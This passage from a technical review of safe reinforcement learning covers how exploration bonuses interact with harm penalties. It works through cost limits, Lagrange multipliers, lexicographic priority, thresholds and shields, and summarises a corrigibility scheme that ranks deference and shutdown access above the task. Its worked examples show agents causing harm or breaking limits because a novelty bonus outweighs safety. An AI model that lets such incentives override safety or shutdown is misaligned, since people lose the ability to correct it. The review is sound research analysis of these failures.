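| Count | 0.40 → 0.37 | 0.42 → 0.79 | 0.62 → 0.72 | 0.50 → 0.61 |
| Entropy | 0.43 → 0.48 | 0.77 → 0.78 | 0.84 → 0.67 | 0.99 → 0.55 |
| Curiosity | 0.31 → 0.49 | 0.27 → 0.32 | 0.76 → 0.74 | 0.77 → 0.63 |

Even the smallest value, 0.27, means the agent spent about 13% of its time in different places. GRM brought behaviour closer to that of the agent without a bonus in only five of the 12 comparisons, and four of those were on the two maps where the bonuses had changed behaviour most.

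Agents that behave differently from those trained without a bonus are not always worse. Agents without a bonus failed to learn the task in two of ten runs on both maps with doors, and in the empty room the corrected entropy agent took the ideal path more reliably than they did. On the map with two doors, the uncorrected entropy agent ignored one door, while the corrected agent learned to open both but moved erratically. On a larger map with a locked door, only agents with the count-based bonus succeeded, in four of ten runs without GRM and six with it. Villalobos-Arias and colleagues conclude that a theoretical guarantee may not show up within a realistic amount of training. None of the maps had a harm penalty.

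### Harm on the way to the best policy

A guarantee about the best policy does not determine what the agent does before it finds that policy. Bahrpeyma (2026) notes in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that when potentials change during training, the theorem does not determine whether they help or hinder learning, or by how much.

For simple agents that store one value per action, a fixed potential has the same effect as adding Φ(s) to the agent's initial estimates. Suppose this gives a harmful state an estimate of 4 when its true value is −1, and each visit moves the estimate 10% of the way towards the true value. An agent that returns until the estimate falls below zero makes 16 harmful visits, even though its final policy is perfect. A designer who suspects that a state is dangerous can give it a low potential to make the agent more cautious.

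Deducting the bonus later does not prevent early harm either. Until the agent has learned about the deduction, it responds to the bonus as if it were real, so the one-step agent still makes its 100 harmful entries. An agent that planned far enough ahead to foresee the deduction would ignore the bonus, which would then cause no extra harm but also not help the agent explore. With this correction, better planning should therefore reduce the harm the bonus causes, though no experiment has tested this.

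The successful variant of ADOPS has the opposite timing problem. It applies no correction at first because early value estimates are unreliable, so the agent receives the full bonus when it has learned least about what is dangerous.

Forbes and colleagues lengthened the Cliff Walking grid to 50 squares and trained agents with no bonus, with random network distillation and with PBIM. The PBIM agents earned significantly more than those without a bonus, but average returns for all three groups stayed below −100, which the researchers interpret as agents exploring and then falling off the cliff. Only the PBIM agents had begun to break out of this pattern by the end of training.

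## Raising the price of harm

Designers can also keep the bonus unchanged and raise the penalty weight λ, so that each unit of harm reduces the agent's reward more. A fixed λ is hard to choose because an agent may ignore a low one and stop doing its task under a high one. Some algorithms avoid this choice by adjusting λ during training, but they raise it only after the agent has exceeded its limit on harm.

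### A sweep of fixed penalties

SafeLife is a grid game for studying side effects, the damage an agent does on the way to its goal. *Introducing the SafeLife Leaderboard* (Wainwright, 2020) gives the example of a household robot that should fetch coffee without stepping on the cat. In the game, described in detail in *SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019), each cell lives or dies according to how many living neighbours it has. The agent earns points for building patterns on blue squares or for removing red cells. Green patterns stand in the way and earn nothing, and a careless agent easily destroys them.

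The simplest penalty charges the agent λ for every cell that changes from its starting state, and refunds λ if the agent restores the cell. It covers every kind of cell outside the goals, not just the green ones, because real designers could not list every side effect in advance. The benchmark then judges the trained agent by a separate formula:

score = 75 × reward + 25 × (1 − steps/1000) − 200 × side effects

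Partnership on AI's *SafeLife* defines reward as the share of available points the agent earned, and side effects as the share of existing patterns it disrupted. An agent that does nothing scores zero, and practised humans score in the low to mid 90s. An agent that earns half the points in 1,000 steps scores 37.5 before side effects are subtracted, and loses all of it if it disrupts 19% of the patterns.

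Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning* reports how agents behaved under different values of λ on three tasks:

- **Building patterns.** Agents earned a fairly high reward or caused few side effects, but never both. Every agent in the sweep scored below zero, so doing nothing would have been better.
- **Removing patterns.** Agents scored well, and the exact value of λ hardly mattered while it was small. Above about 0.35, performance dropped quickly, and side effects then fell almost to zero because the agents had given up on the task. In between, both performance and safety were poor.
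- **Finding the exit.** Larger penalties reduced side effects, but a lot of damage remained. No agent reliably learned to walk through the yellow patterns, which grow back, instead of the fragile green ones.

A linear sum can easily produce such an abrupt switch. Suppose that removing a red cell earns 1 point and changes three other cells. Removal increases the total reward only if λ is below a third. A method that changed fewer cells would still increase it at a higher λ, but an agent that has stopped removing cells is unlikely to discover such a method.

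None of these agents had a novelty bonus. In the example, a bonus of 0.5 for each removal would move the switching point from 0.33 to 0.5. A λ of 0.4, which stops the agent when there is no bonus, would then let it do damage until the bonus faded, after which it would stop working.

Raising λ also increases the penalty for everything the cost function counts, harmful or not. Some SafeLife boards contain spawners, which create new cells at random. Wainwright and Eckersley found that penalised agents did more damage to the patterns around spawners than unpenalised ones, because every new cell counted as a change and destroying it reduced the penalty. Side effects fell by 30–50% early in training, as the agents learned to concentrate on their goals, but later gains in performance made the agents no safer.

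### Letting training set λ

In the constrained problem, the designer chooses a limit d on the expected total cost C and leaves the price of harm to the algorithm. Let R be the expected return, including any bonus. The method combines the two in one expression:

L = R − λ·(C − d), with λ ≥ 0

Training adjusts the policy to raise L and adjusts λ to lower it. If C is above d, raising λ lowers L indefinitely, so a policy that exceeds the limit cannot be the solution. If C is below d, L is lowest when λ is zero, where it equals R. The policy with the highest L under the worst possible λ is therefore the one with the highest R within the limit.

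The slope of L with respect to λ is −(C − d), and moving down this slope gives the update rule:

λ ← max(0, λ + step size × (C − d))

The multiplier settles only when the cost exactly meets the limit or λ has reached zero.

Suppose harmful behaviour earns a bonus of 2 per unit of cost. The agent gains 2 − λ for each unit, so it benefits from harm while λ is below 2. If λ starts at zero, the step size is 0.01 and the agent exceeds its cost limit by 5 per episode, each update adds 0.05 to λ. It takes 40 updates for λ to reach 2, and the agent exceeds its limit throughout. If each update uses ten episodes, the agent goes through 400 episodes and incurs 2,000 units of cost above the limit.

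A larger step size shortens the wait but makes λ overshoot, and even a small one can leave the agent alternating between exceeding the limit and obeying it. Suppose the limit is 25, and the agent incurs a cost of 30 when harm increases its net reward and 0 when it does not. One more update takes λ to 2.05, and the agent stops causing harm. Its cost is now 25 below the limit, so λ drops by 0.25 to 1.80. The agent then exceeds the limit for five updates, stops for one, and repeats the cycle. Its average cost over the cycle is exactly 25, although it exceeds the limit five times out of six. Whether the final policy is safe depends on when training ends. Real agents usually change more gradually.

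### When the bonus keeps changing

The λ that outweighs today's bonus may be too low for tomorrow's. If the bonus in the example rises from 2 to 3 per unit of cost, λ needs another 20 updates to catch up. If the bonus keeps rising by an amount g at every update, λ has to rise just as fast, which requires an average excess cost of

g / step size

With g = 0.02 and a step size of 0.01, the agent averages 2 units over its limit while the rise continues. If g is above 0.05, λ never catches up with an agent that is 5 units over.

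An empowerment bonus could rise in this way while an agent gains new abilities. A novelty bonus instead fades as the agent explores, so the agent's cost can fall below the limit, and λ then drifts down too. When the agent later learns to open a door, it meets new states at full novelty while λ is still low. Raising λ from 0.5 back to 2 takes 30 updates when the cost exceeds the limit by 5. Random network distillation, which rescales its bonus during training, and EIPO, which adjusts the weight of the task reward, also change the λ that the agent needs. These delays follow from the update rule, and their size in practice depends on how quickly the policy responds.

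### Rare disasters under an average limit

A limit of 25 on the average cost allows an agent to incur a cost of 25 in every episode, or a cost of 1,000 in one episode out of 40 and none in the rest. If each unsafe step has a cost of 1, as in Safety Gym, that one episode could consist of 1,000 unsafe steps. Because L contains only the average cost, the penalty weighted by λ is the same for both policies.

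Training can also miss rare harm. Suppose one episode in 1,000 causes a disaster with 50,000 units of harm, and all the others are harmless. The average is 50 units per episode, twice the limit. But an update based on 20 episodes has a 98% chance of containing no disaster, in which case λ falls by up to 0.25. When a disaster does occur, λ jumps by about 25. The penalty weight λ is therefore highest just after a disaster and drifts down until the next one.

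### Exploration under a cost limit

Some researchers have joined exploration objectives directly to a cost limit. Yang and Spaan (2023), in *CEM*, removed the task reward and trained agents to explore as evenly as possible within the limit:

maximise H(states visited), subject to expected total cost ≤ d

Here H is entropy. The algorithm adjusts λ with the update rule above, using undiscounted costs. Yang and Spaan give the example of an electric car, whose battery use counts in full no matter how late in the journey it happens.

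Entropy makes the trade-off more gradual than a fixed bonus per unit of cost does. If an agent could move freely between states, the best share of time for each state would be proportional to

exp(−λ × cost per step)

With 90 safe states and 10 hazardous ones that cost 1 per step, the agent spends 10% of its time in hazards at λ = 0. The share falls to 2.5% at λ ≈ 1.5, which meets a cost limit of 25 per 1,000 steps, and to 0.1% at λ ≈ 4.7. Because the share falls gradually, the multiplier can settle at an intermediate value instead of overshooting it. But no finite λ brings the share to zero, because a first visit to a neglected state always increases entropy.

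Yang and Spaan tested the method in five simulated environments, with 10 runs in each. An agent that maximised entropy without regard to the limit explored widely, including the dangerous areas, and broke the limit. Another agent, with a multiplier and a novelty-style bonus that was larger for states far from others it had visited, became safe but explored less. It made little progress in three of the environments, including both from Safety Gym. Only the constrained entropy agent ended up exploring widely within the limit. A multiplier can thus control an exploration bonus by the end of training, but it sometimes reduces the exploration the bonus was meant to produce.

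*Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2023) moved the harmful part of learning into a simulator. A "safe guide" trained there with a reward for the distance it moved at each step and a penalty for harm, scaled by a multiplier. A second agent, the student, then learned the task in a new environment. At the first unit of harm in an episode, the guide took over for the rest of that episode. The student also earned a reward for acting like the guide, weighted by the safety multiplier, so it had less reason to imitate the guide once its own behavior was safe.

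In three navigation environments, this method stayed within the cost limit throughout the student's training. The only other method to do so already had an expert policy for the task. Agents that learned from scratch broke the limit early, and in the hardest environment they never became safe. But the comparison leaves out harm during the guide's training. The guide is also useful only if hazards work the same way in the simulator and the new environment. And unlike methods meant to prevent violations during learning, it takes over after the first harm, which is too late if that harm is irreversible.

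*Safe Entropic Agents under Team Constraints* (Aydeniz, Marchesini and colleagues, 2025) extends entropy-based exploration to teams, with cost limits for individual agents and for the team as a whole. The method reduced unsafe behaviour by up to 50% while matching or beating common methods on the task.

### A penalty that grows with the excess

Wolf, Fatkhullin and He (2026), in *Global Optimality for Constrained Exploration via Penalty Regularization*, replace the multiplier with a penalty on the square of the excess cost:

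maximise H − k·(excess)²

The excess is C − d when the agent is over the limit and zero otherwise, and k is a fixed weight. One more unit of cost lowers the objective by 2k × excess, so this penalty rises as soon as the excess does. With a bonus of 2 per unit of cost, the agent stops where 2k × excess equals 2, which is an excess of 1/k, or 0.1 when k = 10. If the bonus rises to 3, the excess grows to 0.15, but the agent does not spend 20 updates in violation while a multiplier climbs. The drawback is that the agent always ends up slightly over the limit, though the designer can compensate by setting the limit a little lower than necessary.

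Wolf and colleagues prove that the final policy comes within any chosen tolerance ε of the best permitted entropy and exceeds the harm limit by at most ε in expectation. An earlier guarantee for a multiplier method covered only averages over training, which an agent could satisfy even if it broke the limit five times out of six. The number of simulated episodes the new proof requires grows roughly as 1/ε⁶, so halving the tolerance takes about 64 times as many episodes. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, and that some multiplier would give the same best value as the constrained problem. It does not limit harm before training produces the final policy.

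They compared the method with a tuned multiplier method in two environments. One was a grid world. In the other, a cart had to swing a pole upright without leaving a permitted stretch of track. The table gives the share of policies from late in training that met each condition, over 10 runs in the grid world and five with the cart:

| Condition | Squared penalty | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| Grid world, excess at most 0.1 | 97.2% | 65.3% |
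| Grid world, excess at most 0.01 | 92.4% | 51.0% |
| Cart, excess at most 0.1 | 96.9% | 70.0% |
| Cart, excess at most 0.01 | 94.5% | 53.3% |
| Cart, pole swung up for over 60 steps | 86.1% | 41.6% |

In the grid world, the multiplier method kept crossing back and forth over the limit, much like the agent in the worked example. The squared penalty was also easy to tune. Once k was large enough to enforce the limit, raising it further hardly changed the final entropy, though it slowed training. Training took about 2,200 epochs with k = 0.005 and 10,000 with k = 100.

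A very high k did not stop these agents from exploring, whereas a high λ made SafeLife agents give up. One likely reason is that the squared penalty is zero within the limit, so the agent can still act freely. But the environments differ, and the entropy objective itself rewards activity. Neither test included a task reward or a novelty bonus. The table also excludes harm from earlier in training, which could increase if a high k makes the agent take longer to become safe.

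### Why agents underestimate costs

A large penalty for harm has little effect if the agent expects the harm to be small. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding et al., 2025) shows that learned estimates of future harm tend to be too low. This happens because training favors the action with the lowest estimated harm, and the lowest of several noisy estimates is often too low by chance.

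For example, suppose two actions each have a true cost of 10, and each estimate is equally likely to be 8 or 12. The lower of the two is 8 three times out of four, so it averages 9. With four such actions, it averages 8.25. The agent then uses this estimate to work out the cost of earlier actions, so those estimates are too low as well. If each step lowers the estimate by another unit, the error builds up to 9 with a discount factor of γ = 0.9.

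Gao and colleagues compared the cost estimates from two existing methods, one of them a multiplier method with extra terms to reduce overshooting, with the average cost over 1,000 episodes. They found that both methods consistently underestimated cost in several environments. They argue that this matters most in high-cost regions, where it makes dangerous actions with high rewards look safe.

The error is probably also larger in places the agent hardly knows, because estimates based on little data are noisier. This is an inference, but it matters for exploration bonuses, which are largest in the same places. Suppose that after n entries to a harmful state the agent underestimates the cost by κ/√n, where κ sets the size of the error. The one-step agent with a count-based bonus then enters as long as

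β/√n > λ·(c − κ/√n)

which gives about

(β/(λc) + κ/c)² entries.

With β = 1, c = 1 and κ = 2, a λ of 0.1 leads to 144 entries instead of 100, and a λ of 1 leads to nine instead of one. About four entries remain however high the designer sets λ, because the agent does not yet believe the state is harmful.

The remedy that Gao and colleagues propose, called MICE, works like a novelty bonus in reverse. It keeps a memory of states where the agent has recently incurred a cost. It then adds an extra "intrinsic cost" to any state that resembles them:

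intrinsic cost = √(sum of similarities to the 10 nearest unsafe states)

Unlike a count-based bonus, this cost grows as the agent collects more bad experiences nearby. The algorithm gives the intrinsic cost more weight when it underestimates the measured costs, and less when it overestimates them. This adjustment is meant to keep the agent from becoming too cautious.

The experiments compared MICE with other methods on four navigation tasks and four tasks in which simulated robots had to run without breaking a speed limit, with six runs per method. MICE greatly reduced violations during training while earning similar or higher rewards. In the running tasks, its average cost stayed within the limit throughout training. Adding a constant to every cost estimate worked less well. It lowered the rewards, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3. The benefit therefore seems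 to come from where MICE raises the estimates rather than from general caution.

None of these agents had a novelty bonus, so the experiments do not show whether MICE would counteract one. The proof that MICE's estimates become accurate assumes that the agent tries every action in every state infinitely often, including the harmful ones. The memory contains only harm that has already happened, so it gives no warning of a new kind of hazard, for which a novelty bonus would be highest. Gao and colleagues suggest filling the memory from existing records in fields such as self-driving, where collecting unsafe examples is too expensive. This would warn the agent about known hazards before it meets them.

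## Putting safety strictly first

Whatever the penalty weight, a large enough exploration bonus can outweigh the penalty for harm. Under lexical priority, the agent first compares its options on safety alone, then uses task reward, and after that the bonus, only to choose among equally safe options. No bonus can then outweigh recorded harm, but the rule is hard to apply when the agent has to estimate how safe each option is.

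### Ranking the objectives

Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, define the ranking for any number of objectives. With safety, task and bonus in that order, and Π as the set of all policies, it narrows the choice in three steps:

Π₁ = the policies in Π with the lowest expected cost

Π₂ = the policies in Π₁ with the highest expected task reward

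Π₃ = the policies in Π₂ with the highest expected bonus

The agent may use any policy in Π₃. Suppose it has four to choose from:

| Policy | Cost | Task reward | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| B | 0 | 5 | 3 |
| C | 0 | 4 | 50 |
| D | 1 | 9 | 1,000 |

Policy D is ruled out first because of its cost, then C because of its task reward, and B is chosen over A for its higher bonus. D would still be ruled out if its bonus were a million.

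A linear sum can reproduce this ranking. With β = 0.02 and λ = 25, the totals are 5.02 for A, 5.06 for B, 5 for C and 4 for D. But if D's bonus rises to 10,000, its total becomes 184 and the agent chooses D despite the harm.

### When a large penalty is enough

If the agent has finitely many policies and the rewards are bounded, some finite λ always puts safety first. It is enough that

λ > (largest possible gain in task reward and weighted bonus) / (smallest nonzero difference in cost)

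In the example, the largest gain is 24 and the smallest difference in harm is 1, so any λ above 24 works. If two policies differed only by a 1% chance of one unit of harm, λ might have to exceed 2,400. Designers rarely know the largest gain or the smallest difference in advance, and both can change when the agent learns to open a door.

No finite λ puts safety strictly first in every environment. With λ = 1,000,000, an agent will still accept a one-in-two-million chance of one unit of harm for a gain of 1, and raising λ only lowers the chance of harm it will accept for that gain. Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, express strict priority as the axiom that any chance of the unsafe outcome is worse than every completely safe option. This contradicts the continuity axiom of standard utility theory, under which, if an option ranks between a better and a worse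 one, some gamble between those two is exactly as good as it. Without continuity, a single number can no longer represent the preferences, but Melvin Hausner proved in 1954 that a list of numbers compared in order still can.

One way to enforce this ranking in a sum is to give forbidden actions a value of minus infinity, as Rietz, Schaffernicht and colleagues (2023) do in *Prioritized Soft Q-Decomposition for Lexicographic Reinforcement Learning*. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026) notes that picking the right action in a given state only requires forbidden actions to have a lower value than the best permitted one. But a fixed penalty can't guarantee this if the bonus can grow.

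Strict priority also differs from a limit on harm, which lets the agent cause harm up to that limit while seeking novelty. Shakerinava and colleagues give the example of an agent that has to get past a dangerous region. A penalty or a nonzero limit can lead the agent to cut through a corner of the region, while strict priority sends it all the way round. A limit of zero also sends it all the way round, but if every path carries some risk, no path meets that limit. Strict priority still picks the least risky path in that case.

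Putting safety strictly first may be too cautious for most tasks. A delivery robot that put minimizing collision risk strictly first would never leave the depot if waiting there were even slightly safer. Shakerinava and colleagues accept that the approach suits only objectives that nobody wants to trade off, and that such objectives may be uncommon.

### Near-ties and tolerances

Suppose an agent estimates that one action has a 0.100 probability of causing an accident and another has a 0.101 probability. Under strict priority for safety, the agent picks the first, even if the second earns far more task reward. But the estimated difference may be noise. For a true difference of this size to be twice its standard error, the agent would have to try each action about 720,000 times, causing about 145,000 accidents in total.

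The bonus has even less influence, because it counts only when two actions tie on both safety and task reward, and noisy estimates almost never tie. The exception is an agent that keeps its estimates in a table and has not yet encountered harm or task reward, so every entry is still zero. The bonus alone then determines the agent's actions, while the agent knows least about what is dangerous.

The usual remedy is a tolerance τ. The agent keeps every action whose estimated safety is within τ of the best, then compares those actions on task reward. With τ = 0.005, it keeps both actions.

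But the agent can make this small concession at every step. In a common way of learning the estimates, which *gTLO* (2022) describes, each safety value assumes that the agent will act as safely as possible from the next step on. At the next step, however, the agent uses the tolerance again. Skalse and colleagues prove that the total loss of safety can reach

τ/(1 − γ)

With τ = 0.005 and γ = 0.99, this is 0.5, so an agent that could have kept its expected discounted number of accidents at 0.1 may end up at 0.6. To keep the total loss below 0.05, τ must be below 0.0005, and then the doubtful difference of 0.001 again determines which action the agent takes.

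Even so, a tolerance limits the loss a bonus can cause. Multiplying β by a thousand may lead the agent to use up the whole tolerance at every step, but the loss cannot exceed τ/(1 − γ) if the safety estimates are accurate.

### Learning with ranked objectives

Skalse and colleagues developed two families of algorithms for learning such policies. The simpler one keeps a separate table of values for each objective. At each step, the agent does the following:

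1. With a small probability, it takes a random action.
2. Otherwise, it keeps the actions within τ of the best on the first objective.
3. It repeats this for each lower objective, using only the actions that remain, and picks at random from the final set.

When the agent updates its estimates for a lower-priority objective, it assumes that its next action will also be one that the higher-priority objectives allow.

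The researchers prove that this method eventually finds a policy that is best under the ranking. The proof assumes finitely many states and actions, bounded rewards, learning rates that shrink suitably, and either discounting or episodes that are guaranteed to end. It also requires τ to be smaller than the smallest difference between the values of any two actions, which is usually unknown beforehand. Read literally, this condition rules out exact ties, so the lower objectives would never affect the choice of action. The proof seems to need only that τ be smaller than the smallest nonzero difference.

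The agent must also try every action, including harmful ones, infinitely often in every state. When it acts at random, it does not apply the ranking. Skalse and colleagues state that their algorithms learn a safe final policy but do not guarantee safety during training.

Their other family of algorithms adjusts a neural-network policy directly. It improves the first objective, then improves the second while Lagrange multipliers keep the first near the level already reached. Like the multipliers used for cost limits, these take time to adjust when a lower-priority objective starts to influence the policy more strongly.

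The researchers compared both families with three algorithms for constrained problems, running each ten times in three environments with a cost and a task reward:

- **Balancing a pole on a cart.** The cart had to stay inside a safe zone. All the ranked methods learned fairly safe policies, and the value-based one earned the most reward of the safer agents.
- **Crossing a grid with unsafe squares.** One move in ten went in a random direction. The value-based method was the safest but earned no reward at all. The policy-based methods were about as safe as two of the constrained ones and earned the most reward.
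- **Driving through a busy junction.** Every method caused about as many collisions as a random driver, although their task rewards rose.

If every route to the goal in the grid carries some risk, strict priority requires the agent to earn nothing. Skalse and colleagues describe the result at the junction as failing gracefully, because the agents still improved on the lower objective. This is not reassuring for safety, because an agent that cannot tell which actions are safer chooses by its lower objectives, which would include an exploration bonus.

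### Thresholds and their failures

Another way to leave room for lower-priority objectives is to set a fixed threshold and treat everything above it as equally good. For a trip, a tolerance might allow arriving up to 20% later than the fastest possible time, while a threshold might allow any arrival within 30 minutes. Thresholded methods date from 1998, and their failures matter here because an exploration bonus has no effect unless the higher-priority objectives leave room for it.

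Peter Vamplew and colleagues found that the standard method fails when the objective with the threshold accumulates over an episode, as a harm penalty usually does, because the method accounts only for future rewards and penalties. Suppose the threshold allows one broken vase per episode. After breaking one, the agent counts only future breakages, so it treats a second as within the limit and breaks it. The agent can avoid this mistake by including the harm so far in its description of the state, but it then has many more states to learn about.

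In *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning*, Tercan and Prabhu (2024) found a different failure in a maze where the agent should reach a goal first and avoid bad squares second. Suppose the goal is worth 1, the threshold is 1 and γ is 0.9. Only the last move reaches the threshold, since the move before it is worth 0.9. On all earlier moves, the agent pursues the goal without regard to the bad squares. Without discounting, every move that leaves the goal within reach is worth 1, so the agent never has to reach it.

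They conclude that the method fails whenever the higher-ranked objective gives reward only at a final goal and the lower-ranked one gives no incentive to reach it. A novelty bonus ranked below a goal-reaching task is one such case. The agent would either ignore the bonus or keep exploring and never complete the task.

Thresholds are even harder to handle when outcomes are random. In *An Empirical Investigation of Value-Based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning for Stochastic Environments*, Ding, Vamplew and colleagues (2024) study a two-leg trip from planet A to planet B and back. The goal is to find the fastest plan that succeeds at least 88% of the time. On each leg, the indirect route always succeeds, the faster direct route succeeds 90% of the time, and teleporting takes no time but succeeds 85% of the time. The best plan is to take the direct route out and the indirect route back,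 which succeeds 90% of the time and has an average time of 14.5.

An agent that applies the threshold at B picks the direct route home, because 90% is above 88%. Going direct both ways would succeed only 81% of the time, so the agent must take the indirect route out, and its average time rises to 19.9. If the outward leg offered only the direct route, the same choice at B would put the whole trip below the threshold, even though a safe plan existed. The right choice at B depends on risks elsewhere in the trip, which the standard method does not consider at B.

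Ding and colleagues also warn that small errors can change a decision. The best plan, at 90%, is only two percentage points above the threshold, so an estimate of 87.9% would rule it out. An equally small overestimate can allow an unsafe action. *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) therefore limits its thresholded method to problems that tolerate small local mistakes.

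Tercan and Prabhu propose adjusting the policy directly, in a direction that improves the most important unmet objective without worsening those already met. Seven of ten runs found a policy that succeeded in 90% of episodes when avoiding bad squares came first and speed second, compared with four of ten when reaching the goal came first.

### Ranking deference above the task

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, applies a ranking to corrigibility, the property of an AI system that accepts correction and shutdown. The system's reward has five parts, from most to least important:

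1. **Deference:** 1 for waiting for a person's approval, −1 for acting without it or switching itself off.
2. **Shutdown access:** a penalty for changing the chance that the off switch works.
3. **Truthfulness:** 1 if every statement is true, −1 otherwise.
4. **Low impact:** a penalty for changing how well the system could pursue a range of other goals.
5. **Task reward,** within fixed bounds.

The combination Nayebi calls lexicographic is a weighted sum with gaps between the weights large enough to preserve the order of priorities. This works because every term is bounded. If task reward lies between −1 and 1 and the smallest nonzero impact penalty is 0.1, the weights 34, 23, 22, 21 and 1 satisfy the conditions. If the smallest penalty is 0.001, the weight on low impact must be more than 2,000 times the weight on the task. A bounded exploration bonus could be added in the same way, but an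 empowerment bonus that grows without limit would eventually exceed any fixed gap.

For a single decision, Nayebi proves that the best policy always waits for approval, leaves the switch alone, tells the truth and minimizes its impact, and only then pursues the task. That it waits for approval follows almost directly from rewarding the system for waiting. If the system learns these five goals with small errors, the chance of a violation grows in proportion to the errors. Nayebi also shows that people benefit on average, assuming they switch the system off whenever they expect it to do more harm than good.

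The guarantee is much weaker over many steps. An unsafe act now might bring large rewards later, so the gaps must outweigh the whole discounted future. Larger weights can achieve this only if the discount factor γ is below 1/3 at best. At that value, a reward ten steps away counts about 1/59,000 as much as an immediate one, so the agent barely plans ahead. For higher values, Nayebi suggests clipping the rewards. But clipping every step to the same range does not seem to help once γ reaches 0.5, because later rewards can then outweigh any gain in the current step. The bound on violations also loosens quickly as the number of steps grows. At γ = 0.3, with the same errors and gaps, it is about 73,000 times as large for ten steps as for one.

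Nayebi also proves that no general procedure can determine whether a system that attackers can modify will ever break the rules, though checks over a limited number of steps remain possible. The work is theoretical, and Nayebi treats the accuracy of the five learned measures as the main remaining problem.

### Learning what counts as safe

Strict priority for safety protects only what the safety measure covers. If the cost function leaves out vases, breaking a vase scores the same on safety as walking round it, and the exploration bonus may lead the agent to break it.

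Even for recorded harms, the agent has to learn which actions cause them, and its initial risk estimates strongly affect which actions it tries. Suppose a familiar action has a 10% chance of an accident and the agent has never tried any other. If untried actions start with an estimated risk of zero, a new action looks safer, so an agent that puts safety first chooses it. If they start at 100%, the agent avoids the new action forever, even if it is perfectly safe, because it never collects the evidence that would correct the estimate.

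The method of Rietz and colleagues first learns the top-ranked objective without any restrictions, then keeps to the ranking while it learns the lower ones. If the top objective is safety, the agent has to do the dangerous part of its learning before the protection starts, perhaps in a simulator.

Ranking the exploration bonus below safety and task reward keeps it from outweighing known harm, but does not necessarily lead the agent to find out what else is harmful. In the alarm environment of Viteri and colleagues, for example, a count-based bonus would still favour playing with the display over inspecting the alarm if the two tied on safety and task reward.

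### Experiments with a bonus ranked last

No published experiment appears to have ranked objectives strictly, with safety at the top and a bonus for novelty, surprise or control at the bottom. C-MORE puts self-maintenance ahead of curiosity, but not strictly, and the correct-answers-only rule of ExpDis protects correctness rather than safety. Rietz and colleagues come close. Their simulated robots earn a reward for varying their actions, and the final policy chooses only among actions that the higher-priority objectives permit. But this reward is also part of those higher-priority objectives, and it encourages randomness in the robot's own behaviour rather than new discoveries.

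EIPO (Chen et al.) ranks task reward above the exploration bonus and has no separate level for safety. A version that put safety first would need a second reference policy, trained only for safety. It would presumably share EIPO's weakness early in training, when the reference policy is still poor and easy to match.

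## Blocking unsafe actions and exploring within a safe set

Ranking safety first changes which actions an agent prefers, but the agent still has to learn what is harmful, often by causing harm. A shield is a separate component that restricts what the agent can do. It checks each action against a safety rule and blocks or replaces any that could break the rule. The check ignores reward, so no exploration bonus can override it, however large. But the check relies on a model of the environment, and exploration bonuses draw agents to the places where such models are least accurate.

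### From a safety rule to a list of permitted actions

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, explain the method with a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, and between 0 and 1 litre per second flows out. The agent controls the valve and has to learn how to save energy. Building the shield takes four steps:

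1. The designers write the safety rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about sequences of events. Part of the rule for the tank is G(level > 0) ∧ G(level < 100), where G means "at every step" and ∧ means "and". The rest requires the valve to keep each new setting for at least three seconds, which limits wear.
2. They write a simplified model of the dynamics that matter for the rule. It covers everything that could happen next, such as the range of possible inflows, but needs no probabilities. It leaves out the heater, whose energy use the agent will learn about.
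3. A program treats the model as a game against the environment. It starts with every state that obeys the rule, removes any state where each available action could lead outside the set, and repeats this until nothing changes. From every state that remains, the agent can keep obeying the rule whatever the environment does.
4. In each of these states, the shield permits the actions that are certain to stay inside the set and blocks the others.

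If the agent opens the valve at 94 litres, it has to leave it open for three seconds. Up to 6 litres can flow in, which could bring the level to the forbidden 100. From 93 litres the level can reach only 99, so the shield blocks opening the valve above 93. The shield can either give the agent a list of permitted actions before each choice or replace an unsafe choice afterwards.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that an agent with a shield never breaks the rule, during training or later, whatever its learning algorithm. A Lagrange multiplier, by contrast, rises only after the agent has exceeded its limit. Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that the shield interferes as little as possible, because it blocks an action only if taking it could make a violation unavoidable in some environment that fits the model.

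The guarantee holds only while the real environment behaves as the model allows. If the inflow can reach 3 litres per second, opening the valve at 93 litres can bring the level to 102. If the model omits a second inlet, an agent that learned to open it could flood the tank without taking a blocked action. The rule also doesn't cover temperature, so the shield wouldn't stop the agent from scalding someone.

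### Shields that learn their model

Designers rarely have a complete model, so many recent shields estimate one from data and accept a small risk. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, assume that the designers know which outcomes are possible but not how likely each one is. Their shield permits an action if

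P(no violation in the next h steps) ≥ 1 − θ

on the assumption that the agent acts as safely as possible afterwards. In their main setting, h is 100 and θ is 0.05. If no action passes the test, the shield permits only those within one percentage point of the safest.

They ran each setting 100 times in five simulated environments. In one, called crossroads, the agent picks one of two roads and follows it for 100 steps, and the more rewarding road is dangerous. In another, called gravity, it visits checkpoints near a gravity well and has to avoid crashing. The table gives the final policy's reward and its share of unsafe episodes:

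| Shield | Crossroads | Gravity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9.57, 40.1% unsafe | 30.35, 99.2% unsafe |
| 25 steps ahead | 9.57, 40.1% | 22.16, 21.5% |
| 75 steps ahead | 9.57, 40.1% | 13.55, 6.9% |
| 100 steps ahead | 5.12, 0.0% | 8.27, 4.0% |
| 200 steps ahead | 5.12, 0.0% | 1.24, 1.5% |

The agent without a shield paid a large penalty for violations, but it earned rewards often enough to outweigh that penalty. At the crossroads, a shield that looked 75 steps ahead gave no protection. In the gravity environment, looking further ahead made the agent safer but much less successful. Part of that loss of success came from not having the true probabilities. A shield given them was about as safe (4.5%) as the learned shield looking 100 steps ahead, and its agent earned 19.86.

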